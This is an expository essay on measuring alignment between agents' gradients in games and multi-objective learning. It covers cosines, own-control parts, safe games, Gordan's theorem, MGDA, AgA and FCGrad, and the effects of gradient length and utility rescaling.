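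*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) studies what happens in every game with two players and two actions when each player keeps following the gradient of its own expected payoff with respect to its own probability. The two probabilities together give a point in a square. If the direction of movement points out of the square, it is replaced with its projection onto the boundary. The paper proves that with infinitesimally small steps, the players' average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, a state from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This holds even when the strategies themselves never converge.

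The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Starting at p = q = 1/2, both probabilities fall to zero, where the projected gradient vanishes and the players stop. Each player then receives 1, down from 2.25 at the start. The joint move (1, 1) from this state would raise both utilities at a rate of 3, but neither player can make that move alone.

The simultaneous gradient omits half of the gradient entries, the terms 4 − p and 4 − q, which describe what each player's cooperation is worth to the other. Agents with quite different interests can therefore move in exactly the same way. Suppose that both players had the utility −p − q − pq. Their interests would be identical, with a gradient cosine of +1 everywhere, but their simultaneous gradient would still be (−1 − q, −1 − p), so someone who watched only p and q could not tell this game from the prisoner's dilemma.

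A game whose simultaneous gradient is the gradient of a single function is a *potential game* in the strict sense that Balduzzi and co-authors use. The prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs is a potential game, so the players behave as though they shared the objective −p − q − pq. That function is highest at mutual defection, where the sum of their actual utilities is lowest.

A game can have a potential even when the players' full gradients are exactly opposed. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* gives an example in which player 1's loss is x² + y² and player 2's is −(x² + y²). The full gradients point in opposite directions everywhere except at the origin, where both are zero, but the simultaneous gradient is the gradient of x² − y². Player 1 lowers its loss by moving x towards zero, and player 2 lowers its loss by moving y away from zero.

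In general, no such function exists, and the players need not settle anywhere. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the losses xy and −xy. The full gradients are again exactly opposed everywhere except at the origin, but the players now circle the origin at a constant distance when their steps are infinitesimal. The cosine is −1 in both games even though the players move differently, so the full gradient cosine does not determine how the agents will move, just as it cannot be inferred from their movement.

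### Self-interest without harm

Balduzzi (2017), in *Strongly-Typed Agents are Guaranteed to Interact Safely*, turned the own-control comparison into a safety criterion for interacting algorithms. A move is *safe* if it raises no player's loss to first order, and a game is safe if every player can follow its own gradient safely. For two players who control separate variables, this requires both parts of the dot product to be zero or positive at every state.

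The definition covers different arrangements of control. In what Balduzzi calls a *block game*, each player changes only its own variables, as in ordinary game theory. In an *open game*, every player can change all the variables, so the safety test is the sign of the full dot product. The full and own-control comparisons are therefore the same test under different assumptions about which variables each player can change.

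In a safe block game, each player's step up its own utility gradient raises its own utility without lowering anyone else's, so nobody loses when all players follow their own interests in small enough steps. Balduzzi proves that gradient descent in a safe game converges to a Nash equilibrium if the losses are smooth, each loss is convex in its player's own variables, and the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded. The proof uses a weighted sum of all the losses, which no player's move can increase.

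A zero or positive full cosine offers no such protection. With u₁ = x − y and u₂ = x + y, the full cosine is zero, yet agent 2 lowers agent 1's utility by raising y. If both parts of the dot product are zero or positive, so is their sum, but a zero or positive sum can include a negative part.

A potential does not prevent one player from harming another, either. In Balduzzi's example, player 1 controls x and has loss xy, while player 2 controls y and has loss xy − 9x. The −9x term has no effect on player 2's behavior, because player 2 cannot change x, but it does affect player 2's loss. At y = 3, each unit by which player 1 lowers x reduces its own loss by 3 and increases player 2's by 6.

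Players in a safe game can still reach an equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another available state. Another of Balduzzi's examples, with the signs reversed to turn losses into utilities, has u₁ = x + 2y and u₂ = 2x + y. Player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and the joint state must stay within a distance of 1 from the origin. The cosine is 0.8 and both parts of the dot product are 2, so each player helps the other by helping itself. The Nash equilibria form a quarter of the circle, including the point (1, 0), where the utilities are 1 and 2. Both players would prefer the point at about (0.71, 0.71), where each gets 2.12. But player 2 can't raise y until player 1 lowers x, and lowering x alone would reduce player 1's utility.

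### Which comparison deserves the name

One argument for comparing full gradients is that it fits ordinary usage. People usually call two agents aligned when they want the same things, and what agents want does not depend on who controls what. Sourbut and colleagues' global measure likewise ignores which agent brings about an outcome. Comparing full gradients also separates the prisoner's dilemma from a constant-sum game, as a measure of alignment should. The prisoners have a joint move that both would accept and that an enforceable contract would let them make, whereas no contract can help both players in a constant-sum game.

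Someone deciding whether to let an agent act on its own wants to know instead how the agent's pursuit of its goals will affect them. This can differ from how they would affect the agent. An agent may help people who would harm it, or harm people who would help it, and a symmetric number averages the two effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain from the joint move (1, 1), but that is little comfort to either if nobody can enforce an agreement to make it. The own-control comparison also has the advantage of covering conduct, because Balduzzi's definition of a safe move applies to any move, including one against the mover's own interest. A player in a constant-sum game who gives up some of its own payoff helps the other player, and no comparison of their utilities would show this.

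On balance, "alignment" is a better name for the full gradient cosine than for the own-control parts. The own-control parts measure what economists call an externality, the effect of one party's choice on another party's welfare, so they already have a good name. Calling them "alignment" would mean describing the prisoners as completely misaligned, and would leave no word for the common interest that makes a contract between them worth writing. The full cosine is not necessarily the better predictor, however. For agents that act independently, the two own-control parts are the relevant measures and should be reported separately.

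Whether agents act independently is sometimes a design choice. A programmer who trains several networks together can update all their parameters in any direction, so moves like (1, 1) are available without anyone's consent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, use this freedom to add a correction to the gradient of the players' total loss, because players who each minimise only their own loss are unlikely to reach the best collective result. Balduzzi and co-authors use it in symplectic gradient adjustment, which changes the direction of the simultaneous gradient so that the players settle at a stable point instead of circling. They acknowledge that a player may then act against its own interest, but accept this because they aim for stability rather than a low loss for each player.

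## More than two agents

Three households live at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each wants the bus stop, which is now at the centre, to be as close to home as possible. If each household's utility is minus its distance from the stop, its gradient has length 1 and points towards its own corner. Any two of these gradients are 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5, so each pair of households has a 60-degree range of directions that would help both. For example, moving the stop a metre towards the midpoint between two homes brings it about half a metre closer to each of them, but a metre further from the third. No small move helps all three, because the gradients add up to zero, which means the households' gains also add up to zero to first order.

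If two agents cannot gain together, no group that includes both of them can gain together either. But a group can be unable to gain together even when each of its pairs could, as in the bus stop example.

Now suppose that three gradients of length 1 have a cosine of −0.4 for each pair. Each agent's favourite move still harms the other two, but a small move along the sum of the gradients helps all three, because it changes each agent's utility in proportion to 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. For the households, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Three gradients with cosines of −0.4 cannot lie in a single plane. Each one rises about 15 degrees above the plane perpendicular to their sum, so all three point partly in the direction of the sum.

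### The condition for a joint gain

Gordan's theorem, which dates from 1873, gives the exact condition. A jointly improving direction exists unless there are weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ = 0

Such weights rule out a joint gain because, for any small move, the weighted average of the agents' gains equals the dot product of the move with the weighted average of their gradients. If the average gradient is zero, the gains also average to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The converse, that a joint gain exists whenever there are no such weights, is harder to prove and follows from the method in the next subsection.

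For two agents with nonzero gradients, the weighted average can be zero only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the theorem extends the two-agent rule to groups. If any agent's gradient is zero, giving that agent all the weight makes the average zero, so no direction raises every agent's utility to first order. The lengths of nonzero gradients don't affect whether the average can be zero, because halving a gradient's weight offsets doubling its length.

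The table of all pairwise dot products, including each gradient's dot product with itself, is enough to apply the theorem. The squared length of a weighted average is the sum of wᵢ × wⱼ × (gᵢ · gⱼ) over all entries, and the average is zero exactly when this sum is zero. The table of cosines is also enough, because the gradients' lengths don't affect whether some weighted average is zero. Checking the entries one at a time or averaging them is not enough, because the answer depends on the particular combination of entries.

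For three agents there is a shortcut. On a random move, two agents disagree with probability θ / 180°. If all three agents vote on the move, either the vote is unanimous or exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The three probabilities of disagreement therefore add up to twice the chance of a split vote. Half of all unanimous votes are in favour, so

chance that all three gain = 1/2 − (sum of the three angles) / 720°

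The group can gain if and only if the three angles add up to less than 360 degrees. The households' angles add up to exactly 360 degrees, so they cannot. If all three cosines are −0.4, the angles add up to about 341 degrees, and about one random move in 37 helps everyone. No rule based on the sum of the angles works for four or more agents, as an example below shows.

Another way to condense the table is to take its determinant, which is the square of the volume of the box that the gradients span. *From Gradient Volume to Shapley Fairness* uses a conflict metric of this kind for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once and each task has its own gradient. A zero determinant is necessary but not sufficient for a group to be stuck. For two gradients of length 1, the determinant is 1 − cos² θ, which is zero both when they point the same way and when they point in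 opposite directions. This is presumably why the paper adds a second metric that takes signs into account.

If the determinant isn't zero, some direction of change benefits every agent. When the variables far outnumber the agents, as the weights of a neural network usually do, the determinant is exactly zero only by coincidence, so nearly every state has such a direction. States without one still matter, because a group ends up at one after exhausting its joint gains. But at most states, it is more useful to ask how much all the agents can gain at once than whether they can.

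### The shortest weighted average

Among all the weighted averages of the gradients, one is the shortest. Call it m. If m is zero, the group has no jointly improving direction. If it isn't, m itself is such a direction, because every agent's gradient satisfies

gᵢ · m ≥ (length of m)²

To see why, suppose that the inequality failed for some agent, and shift a small fraction t of the total weight to that agent's gradient. The squared length of the average changes by

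2t × (gᵢ · m − (length of m)²) + t² × (length of gᵢ − m)²

The first term is negative, and for small t it outweighs the second. The new average would then be shorter than m, which is impossible. This also completes the proof of Gordan's theorem.

Dividing the inequality by the length of m shows that a move along m raises every agent's utility by at least that length per unit of distance. No other direction guarantees more, because in any direction the agent that gains least gains no more than the weighted average of the gains, which is at most the length of m. If all gradients have length 1, the length of m is therefore the largest fraction of its best possible gain that every agent can get at the same time. This fraction is cos(θ/2) for two agents, 26% for the three agents with cosines of −0.4, and zero for the households.

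*Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) turns this idea into an algorithm that repeatedly finds m and takes a step that improves every criterion. Désidéri proves that it converges to a *Pareto-stationary* point, one with no jointly improving direction. As with two agents, such a point need not be efficient, because of the shape of the functions. His earlier report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)* (2009), uses the algorithm as the cooperative phase of a design problem that involves several disciplines. When no joint improvement remains, the designer can stop or go on to a competitive phase, which divides the design variables among the disciplines and treats the rest of the optimization as a game between them.

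Finding m means choosing non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the average as short as possible, which is how *A New Linear Programming Approach and a New Backtracking Strategy* (2024) states the problem. *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) solves it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm:

1. Start with any weighted average of the gradients.
2. Find the agent that would gain least from a move along it.
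3. Shift weight to that agent's gradient for as long as this shortens the average.
4. Repeat until no shift shortens it.

The lengths of the gradients affect which direction the algorithm picks, but not whether a joint gain exists. When both vendors are at the airport, their gradients are (480, 120) and (40, 160), and the shortest weighted average, m, is vendor 2's own gradient. Each vendor gains at least $165 per unit of distance moved in that direction. If both gradients are first scaled to length 1, m lies midway between them instead.

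Whether the method finds a joint gain also depends on which variables it moves together. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) splits a model's parameters into groups, finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients in each group separately, and joins the results. The combined direction improves every objective unless all of its parts are zero, which can happen even when a joint gain exists. In the prisoner's dilemma at mutual defection, raising player 1's probability of cooperating changes the two players' utilities at rates of −1 and 4, and raising player 2's changes them at rates of 4 and −1. Each pair of rates has a weighted average of zero, so the procedure would stop there if it treated the two probabilities as separate groups. The search for m using the full gradients finds the joint move (1, 1).

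Another weakness is that the algorithm stops whenever one agent's gradient is zero, because m is then zero too, even if the others could gain a great deal without making that agent worse off. Ta (2024) applies Désidéri's algorithm to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, and shows that problems with several agents can have many such stopping points. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use the length of m to measure how close a training run is to a Pareto-stationary point. This is a sensible measure of remaining joint gains, but in cases like Ta's, a small value may reflect one agent's indifference instead of a conflict.

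### Mediation with several parties

A mediator between two parties can always propose the direction midway between their preferred ones, unless these are exactly opposed. With three parties, averaging the preferred directions can harm one of them even when another direction would benefit all three. Suppose that two parties want to move due east and the third wants to move at 150 degrees to them. If the mediator adds up the three preferred directions, the third party's gain is proportional to 1 + 2 × cos 150°, or −0.73. All three would gain from any direction within a certain band 30 degrees wide, and m, computed from gradients of length 1, points along the middle of that band.

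Ehtamo and colleagues therefore describe their extension of the mediation procedure to several parties as a non-trivial generalisation of the two-party methods. The extension uses the same kind of simple questions but generates directions that improve the proposal for every party at once.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Murthy and colleagues, 2025) returns to this setting with a mediator who sees only each agent's preferred direction. Its algorithm converges to a Pareto-stationary solution if the agents' objectives have suitable shapes. The algorithm also performed well in experiments where the mediator had to estimate the directions from comparisons between alternatives. However, the paper proves that no algorithm using only directions can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every standard bargaining game. Those two rules for sharing gains depend on how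 much each agent has gained so far, which can't be determined from directions alone.

### What an average cosine leaves out

The mean of the pairwise cosines is the simplest summary of a group, but it doesn't determine whether all the agents can gain together. For example, if four agents have gradients that are all perpendicular to each other, every cosine is 0. In a second group of four, three gradients are identical and the fourth is their exact opposite, so three pairs have a cosine of +1 and three have a cosine of −1. The mean is 0 in both groups. The agents in the first group can all gain from a move along the sum of their gradients, which gives each of them half of its best possible gain. In the second group, no move benefits everyone, because the fourth agent loses whenever the other three gain. The pairwise angles also add up to 540 degrees in both groups, so the shortcut for three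 agents doesn't work for four.

| Group | Mean cosine | Largest share of its best gain that every agent can get at once |
|---|---|---|
| Three gradients at 120° in a plane | −0.50 | 0% |
| Three gradients with cosines of −0.4 | −0.40 | 26% |
| Two identical gradients, one opposite | −0.33 | 0% |
| Four perpendicular gradients | 0 | 50% |
| Three identical gradients, one opposite | 0 | 0% |
| 99 identical gradients, one opposite | 0.96 | 0% |

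A higher mean doesn't make a joint gain more likely in any simple sense. The group in the second row can gain although its mean is lower than the third group's. In general, if all agents but one have the same gradient and the last has the opposite one, the mean cosine for n agents is 1 − 4/n. This approaches 1 as the group grows, but a joint gain remains impossible.

The mean also has a floor that depends on the size of the group. Set the length of every gradient to 1 and add the gradients up. The squared length of the sum is the total of all entries in the table of cosines: n entries of 1, for each gradient with itself, and n(n − 1) entries for the pairs, counted in both orders. Therefore

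squared length of the sum = n + n(n − 1) × mean cosine

The squared length of the sum of the agents' unit gradients cannot be negative, so the mean pairwise cosine among n agents is at least −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −1 for two agents, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven. Many agents cannot all strongly oppose each other, because if two agents oppose a third strongly enough, their own gradients must point partly in the same direction.

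This makes comparisons between groups of different sizes misleading. For two agents, a cosine of −0.1 is a mild conflict that leaves a band of directions 84 degrees wide in which both gain. For eleven agents, −0.1 is the lowest possible mean cosine, and it implies that the gradients, once scaled to length 1, add up to zero and the group has no joint gain left. Ranking groups by mean cosine therefore tends to make large groups look less conflicted than small ones. The squared length of the average scaled gradient ranges from 0 to 1 for any group size, but perpendicular gradients score 1/n for n agents, so the neutral value still depends on group size.

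The last row of the table suggests a problem with the last column too. It seems odd that 99 agents who agree on everything, plus one who objects, get the same score as three households pulling in three directions. The condition for joint gain gives each agent a veto, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will use it. The share in the last column is the relevant number when agents really do have a veto, as in a negotiation that needs unanimous consent. The mean is better for describing how similar a large population's interests are, as long as the groups being compared are the same size.

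### Each agent and the collective gradient

Another way to find the objectors is to compare each agent with the *collective gradient*, the sum of the agents' gradients, which is the gradient of their total utility. (Some researchers use the average, which points in the same direction.) An agent whose cosine with the collective gradient is positive gains from the small move that raises total utility fastest. If all the cosines are positive, the collective gradient is a jointly improving direction. If three agents have identical gradients and a fourth has the opposite gradient, the cosines are +1 for the first three and −1 for the fourth. The mean pairwise cosine is 0, which doesn't show that only one agent objects.

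Every agent may be able to gain from some move even when one agent's cosine with the collective gradient is negative. When both vendors are at the beach, their gradients are (60, −300) and (−100, 20), which sum to a collective gradient of (−40, −280). Total profit rises fastest if vendor 2 does most of the leaving. Vendor 1's cosine with the collective gradient is 0.94 and vendor 2's is −0.06, but both would gain from many other moves. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) states more generally that the plain average of several gradients need not agree with each of them, whereas the shortest weighted average does. The collective gradient also depends on the units of each agent's utility, since rescaling a utility changes the length of its gradient.

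A positive cosine also doesn't always reflect shared interests, because the collective gradient is a sum that includes the agent's own gradient. If n agents have perpendicular gradients of equal length, each has a cosine of 1/√n with the collective gradient. That is 0.5 for four agents and 0.1 for a hundred, even though no agent's favourite move has any effect on the others. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) finds that the gradients of different tasks tend to be perpendicular in practice.

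Several training methods compromise between following the collective gradient and protecting every objective. Chen and colleagues describe CAGrad as choosing, within a set distance of the average gradient, the direction that is best for the objective that gains least. In their version for language models, the user assigns a weight to each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and a cap keeps the correction from favouring an objective beyond its weight. PCGrad instead repairs conflicts pair by pair, removing from one gradient the component that opposes another. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, point out that the sum of these repaired gradients may still conflict with some of the originals. They also found that the widely used optimiser Adam can change a direction that helps every objective into one that doesn't before the update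 is applied to the network, because Adam blends the direction with past ones and rescales its entries.

### AgA and the public goods game

Li and colleagues' method, AgA (altruistic gradient adjustment), was an early attempt to reconcile individual and collective gradients in multi-agent learning. They first compared it with other methods on a small game, in which the result of comparing a player's gradient with the collective gradient depends on whose variables are included. Two players each contribute between 0 and 1 to a common pot, which grows by half and is split equally. Each unit a player contributes therefore lowers that player's payoff by 0.25 and raises the other's by 0.75. The players' gradients with respect to both contributions are (−0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.25), and the collective gradient is their sum, (0.5, 0.5).

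On the full joint state, each player's gradient has a cosine of 0.45 with the collective gradient, because both players would gain if both contributed more. But player 1's own contribution lowers its own payoff at a rate of 0.25 and raises the total at a rate of 0.5. With respect to that contribution alone, the two gradients have opposite signs, so their cosine is −1.

AgA works with losses, so the players move against the adjusted gradient, which is

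collective gradient + λ × (simultaneous gradient + H × collective gradient)

The simultaneous gradient is the one the players follow when each minimizes only its own loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss, and H times the collective gradient is the direction in which the collective gradient's squared length grows fastest. Li and colleagues choose the sign of λ so that the correction pulls the players towards stable fixed points of the collective loss and pushes them away from unstable ones. The method does not check whether individual and collective gradients conflict, and it subtracts the individual gradients when λ is negative, so it does not guarantee that the update serves individual interests.

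In 50 runs of the public goods game, with at most 100 steps each, AgA reached an average total payoff of 2.90 out of a possible 3. Following the collective gradient alone gave 2.81, and following individual gradients gave 2.32. The collective gradient always points towards full contributions in this game, so the gap between 2.90 and 2.81 is probably due more to how fast the two methods converge than to where they converge.

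The larger tests used three runs each. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. AgA's total reward was 105.15, about 56% higher than the next-best method's. In Harvest, where picking too many apples slows their regrowth, AgA led by 33.55 points. Li and colleagues also adapted a battle from the video game StarCraft II so that each of ten agents earned individual rewards for the damage it dealt. AgA's team won 92.64% of its battles against the built-in opponent, 23.61 percentage points more than the next-best method. In the public goods game, each AgA step took nearly three times as long as a step of ordinary gradient learning, but AgA needed only about a third as many steps.

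### FCGrad's conflict test

FCGrad puts the sign of a dot product at the centre of the method. Each agent compares g_ind, the gradient of its own expected return, with g_col, the gradient of the average return of all agents. Without a conflict, it follows (1 − β) × g_ind + β × g_col, where β is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. If the dot product is negative, an agent that is doing no better than average keeps only the part of g_ind that is perpendicular to g_col:

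 g_ind − (g_ind · g_col) / (length of g_col)² × g_col

 An agent that is doing better than average keeps the part of g_col that is perpendicular to g_ind.

Both gradients cover only the agent's own parameters, so this is an own-control comparison. If θ is the angle between them, the projected gradient is sin θ times as long as the original. When each player has a single parameter, gradients with a negative dot product point in exactly opposite directions, so the projected gradient is zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff and raises the average, so FCGrad would leave both players where they started, even at mutual defection. When policies have many parameters, the gradients can conflict without being exactly opposite, so the projection can leave a nonzero update.

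*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* includes a theorem that a small enough update never lowers either the agent's own return or the collective return, but the proof establishes this only to first order. After the projection, the update is perpendicular to one of the gradients, so the change in that gradient's return depends only on curvature. For example, if the agent's own return is x − y and the collective return is y − x², their gradients at (0, 0) are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which conflict. Projecting the agent's own gradient gives (1, 0), and a step of any length e in that direction lowers the collective return by e². The proof also considers only one agent's update at a time. When all agents update together, no agent's update lowers the average return to first order, but it can still lower another agent's return.

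The experiments compared FCGrad with six alternatives in three environments, with four runs of each. In Unfair Coins, each of two agents earns 1 for any coin it collects and loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour, and 15 out of 16 coins are green. The versions of Cleanup and Harvest had four agents, two of which always started in a better place for collecting apples. β was 0.5 in Unfair Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest. The table shows the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns, which is 0 when all agents earn the same.

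| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion (penalties for unequal rewards) | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum, no conflict test | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

A method can produce equal returns while learning little, as inequity aversion did in Harvest, where it was the most equal method. FCGrad combined low inequality with good returns. The worst-off agent did better under FCGrad than under any alternative in all three environments, and in Cleanup FCGrad's average return was comparable to that of agents trained only on the collective return. AgA did not learn Cleanup successfully in these experiments, although it had come first in Li and colleagues' version.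 The two versions differ in the number of agents and their starting positions, so neither result is strong evidence about Cleanup in general.

The most informative comparison is between FCGrad and the weighted sum, which uses the same networks and the same β but never tests for conflict. FCGrad's outcomes were more equal in all three environments, so its handling of conflicts seems to help. FCGrad combines a conflict test with a rule that favours whichever return is lower. PCGrad has a conflict test without that rule, and in Cleanup its outcomes were much less equal than the weighted sum's. This suggests that the rule may account for much of FCGrad's advantage, although the comparison isn't clean because PCGrad also gives both gradients equal weight.

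These results are indirect evidence about the cosine. FCGrad uses only the sign of the dot product, so it treats a cosine of −0.01 as a conflict just like one of −0.99. Neither set of experiments tested whether agents with lower cosines went on to cooperate less or to leave larger joint gains unused. A direct test would record the angles during training, without using them in the updates, and compare them with what the agents later achieve.

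## What rescaling the utilities changes

Suppose that vendor 2 starts keeping its accounts in cents instead of dollars. Its gradient at the airport changes from (40, 160) to (4,000, 16,000), which is a hundred times as long but points in the same direction, so its cosine with vendor 1's gradient is still 0.47. The same holds for any smooth function f with a positive slope, because the chain rule gives

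∇f(u) = f′(u) × ∇u

Replacing a utility u with f(u), where f has a positive derivative, leaves the gradient cosine unchanged. The replacement multiplies the gradient of u by f′(u), which is a positive number at any given state. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine, so it cancels. Examples of such replacements are multiplying a utility by a positive constant, adding a constant to it, and taking the logarithm of a positive utility.

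The slope of f must be positive, which is a stricter condition than preserving the agent's ranking of situations. For example, f(u) = u³ ranks situations exactly as u does, but its slope is zero at u = 0, so the gradient vanishes there and the cosine is undefined.

Researchers who estimate people's preferences rely on a similar fact. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) treats all positive multiples of a linear utility as the same preferences, and picks one representative by making the weights add up to 1 or by giving the weight vector a Euclidean length of 1. Using the gradient cosine amounts to the second choice, because it scales each agent's gradient to length 1 separately at every state.

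Rescaling also preserves other results that depend only on the gradients' directions, such as the width of the band in which two agents both gain and the test for whether a group has a jointly improving direction. But some questions can't be answered without the gradients' lengths.

### Unequal stakes

The length of an agent's gradient is the most it can gain or lose per unit of distance. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the cosine is −1, and each agent loses 1 when the other gains 1. If they are (100, 0) and (−1, 0), the cosine is still −1, but the first agent loses 100 for every 1 the second gains. This difference matters to anyone who can compare the two agents' utilities.

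Gradient lengths can differ this much in practice. In *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot to stay upright while driving to a target around obstacles, using the same wheel motors for both. Each objective has a gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, so the two can be compared in the same way as the gradients of separate agents. Over all training updates, the mean cosine between the gradients was 0.211, and 30.4% of updates had a negative cosine. Huang and colleagues then sorted the updates into thirds by how far the robot was tilting.

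| Tilt | Mean cosine | Updates with a negative cosine | Mean length of balance gradient ÷ mean length of navigation gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.191 | 32.4% | 36.4 |
| Medium | 0.235 | 27.9% | 1.2 |
| High | 0.208 | 30.8% | 1.3 |

Judging by the cosine, the three situations are nearly the same. The lengths tell them apart. With the averages for low tilt, the plain sum of the two gradients lies within 2 degrees of the balance gradient, and a move along it gives navigation only 22% of its best possible gain. With the averages for medium tilt, balance gets 83% and navigation 74%. (These are rough figures, since the averages need not describe any single update.)

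Huang and colleagues responded by making the weights depend on the robot's tilt. The weight on balance rises from 0 when the robot is upright to 1 at 90 degrees, and navigation gets the rest. The resulting policy reached the target in 98% of attempts on a fixed map and 95% on the hardest one, while no other way of coordinating the objectives exceeded 74% on either map. This fits the view that the difference in gradient lengths was the problem but does not prove it, because none of the alternatives used a simple fixed weighting of the two rewards or directly equalised the gradient lengths.

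*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a language model trained to be both helpful and harmless, with a separate gradient for each objective. When the cosine is zero or positive, the method brings the ratio of the gradients' lengths closer to 1 by raising each length to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1/2, for example, would turn the robot's ratio of 36.4 into about 6. The method then shifts the update partway towards the sum of the rescaled gradients, going further when the cosine is higher, but keeps the length of the original sum. When the cosine is negative, it removes the opposing components, as PCGrad does.

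| Version | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Without removal of opposing components | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Without moderation of lengths | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Plain sum of the gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |

Most of the improvement came from moderating the gradients' lengths. In the two versions without this step, the cosine was never negative during training, so a test for conflict had nothing to correct, yet each version produced a model that was worse on both objectives. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* describes a milder case in image processing, where edge detection trained poorly alongside a task with a very similar gradient direction, apparently because of the gradients' sizes.

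The loss of information is not always this serious. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares gradients from 136 datasets of instructions about images. The standard deviation of the gradients' lengths was 39% of the mean. After trimming the most extreme tenth, it was 17%, and the longest gradient was only two or three times as long as the shortest. When lengths vary this little, dot products and cosines will usually lead to similar conclusions.

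### The units of a sum

The collective gradient brings scale back, because adding two gradients requires a rate of exchange between the agents' units. Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is −0.6. Restating agent 2's utility in a unit k times smaller multiplies its gradient by k, and the collective gradient becomes

g₁ + k × g₂ = (1 − 0.6k, 0.8k)

| k | Collective gradient | Agent 1's cosine with it | Agent 2's cosine with it |
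|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (0.8, 0.27) | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 2.4) | −0.32 | 0.95 |

Rescaling the utilities can make either agent look like the obstacle to the common good, even though neither agent's preferences have changed. Both agents gain from a small move along the collective gradient only if the scaling factor k is between 0.6 and about 1.67.

Even if one removes the conflict between the gradients before adding them, the resulting direction can still depend on the units of utility. With PCGrad, neither agent loses to first order whatever the value of k, but *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves that the ratio of their gains is the square of the ratio of their gradient lengths. If one first scales the two corrected gradients to equal length, the gains are proportional to the original gradient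 lengths. Each agent then gets the same fraction of its best possible gain, and the direction no longer depends on k.

The problem matters when machines act for people, as in the games that Sourbut and colleagues study, where each person delegates decisions to one machine. If every machine has exactly its owner's preferences, and the machines together maximise the sum of their own utilities, the outcome is efficient for the owners. But it need not maximise the sum of the owners' utilities unless the scale of every machine's utility differs from its owner's by the same factor. In the table, if the owners have k = 1 and their machines have k = 3, following the machines' collective gradient would hurt owner 1, even though following the owners' own collective gradient would help both owners. Sourbut and colleagues found losses of this kind in simulated games, and no measure that compares each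 machine with its owner after removing scale can detect them.

### Utilities of gambles

The cosine seems to lose its invariance under increasing functions when agents face risk. Suppose agent 1's utilities for three possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 4. The joint state is (x, y), where x and y are the probabilities of the second and third outcomes. Agent 1's expected utility is x + 4y, with gradient (1, 4). Replacing the three utilities with their square roots, 0, 1 and 2, preserves their order but changes the expected utility to x + 2y and the gradient to (1, 2). If agent 2's gradient is (4, 1), the cosine rises from 0.47 to 0.65.

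The chain rule still holds for a function of the expected utility, such as √(x + 4y), whose gradient points along (1, 4). Here the square root is applied before averaging, which changes the agent's preferences among gambles. The original agent 1 is indifferent between the second outcome for certain and a 25% chance of the third (with the first outcome otherwise). After the change, it needs a 50% chance. Because the agent has become more cautious, its cosine with agent 2 need not stay the same.

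When the variables are probabilities, a ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to compute the cosine. If we know only that agent 1 prefers the third outcome to the second and the second to the first, its gradient could point anywhere between 45 and 90 degrees from the x-axis, and the cosine with (4, 1) could be anything between 0.24 and 0.86.

The figures for the vendors rest on the assumption that they care only about expected profit. If each vendor's utility were the square root of its profit, the cosine would be 0.60 instead of 0.47 at the airport, and −0.48 instead of −0.38 at the beach. Sourbut and colleagues' global measure would rise from 0.28 to 0.35.

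### Averages over states

A researcher can summarize a whole training run or game in one number by averaging the cosine over many states. The mean of 0.211 for the robot is such an average. It gives every state equal weight, regardless of the stakes.

Suppose that in nine of ten states, both agents' gradients have length 1 and point the same way, while in the tenth, both have length 100 and point in opposite directions. The mean cosine is 0.8, which suggests that the agents have very similar interests. The mean dot product is (9 − 10,000) / 10, or about −999, because the tenth state, where a great deal is at stake, outweighs all the others.

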